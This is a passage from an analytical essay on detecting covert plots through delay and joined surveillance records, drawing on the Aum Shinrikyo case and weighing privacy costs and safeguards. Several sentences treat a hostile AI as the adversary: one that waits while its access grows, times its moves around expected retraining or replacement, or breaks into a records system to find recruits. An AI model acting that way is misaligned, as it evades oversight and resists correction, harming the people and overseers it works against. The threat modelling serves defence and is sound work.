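Delay is valuable because the adversary may be exposed in some other way in the meantime. For example, an auditor may find the account it uses, or a helper may talk. If the chance of such exposure is 1% a week, a step that takes 20 weeks adds a chance of about 18%, and one that takes a year adds about 41%. Delay is therefore valuable even at a touchpoint where p is zero.

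Defenders still have to use the time. The Japanese police had 124 days and did not finish preparing. An AI adversary may also lose little by waiting, especially if its abilities or access are growing, and the delay could then help it more than it helps the defenders. An adversary that expects its makers to replace or retrain it soon has much more to lose by waiting.

### What joined records cost everyone else

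For the second test in the false-alarm example, investigators would need other information about the people involved, such as their bank payments, journeys, phone contacts and parcels, to tell the 8 true alarms from the 100,000 false ones. They would therefore search the private lives of about 100,000 people who had done nothing wrong. If the authorities joined the records in advance so that software could look for patterns, the system would cover everyone behind all 10 million transactions.

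A plate read shows that a car was on a certain road, but combined with a phone record, a pharmacy payment and a year of other plate reads, it can reveal an illness, an affair or a religion. People who know this may stop going to certain meetings or clinics, even if nobody ever looks at the records. Once a system that combines these records exists, officials may start using it to pursue tax debts or monitor protests. It would also be an attractive target for theft, and an AI adversary that got in could learn who had noticed what, and which people in debt might accept an odd job.

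Authorities can reduce these drawbacks by leaving records where they are and using software to run narrow queries on each database, hiding names until a judge approves their release, deleting data early and logging every search. Each safeguard makes some plans harder to detect. This is particularly true of slow plans, because early deletion removes the old records that a late investigation needs.

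In December 1999, after the subway attack, Japan passed a law aimed mainly at Aum. It allowed surveillance of groups whose members had carried out indiscriminate killings. Critics said it violated religious freedom. Some lawyers who had fought the cult for years thought the law was unnecessary, because the police already had enough power but had been reluctant to use it against a religion.

False alarms harm the people who are wrongly suspected. In 1994, police in Matsumoto suspected a man who had chemicals at home and lived close to where the gas was released. A program that joined records would probably have flagged him too, for the same reasons.
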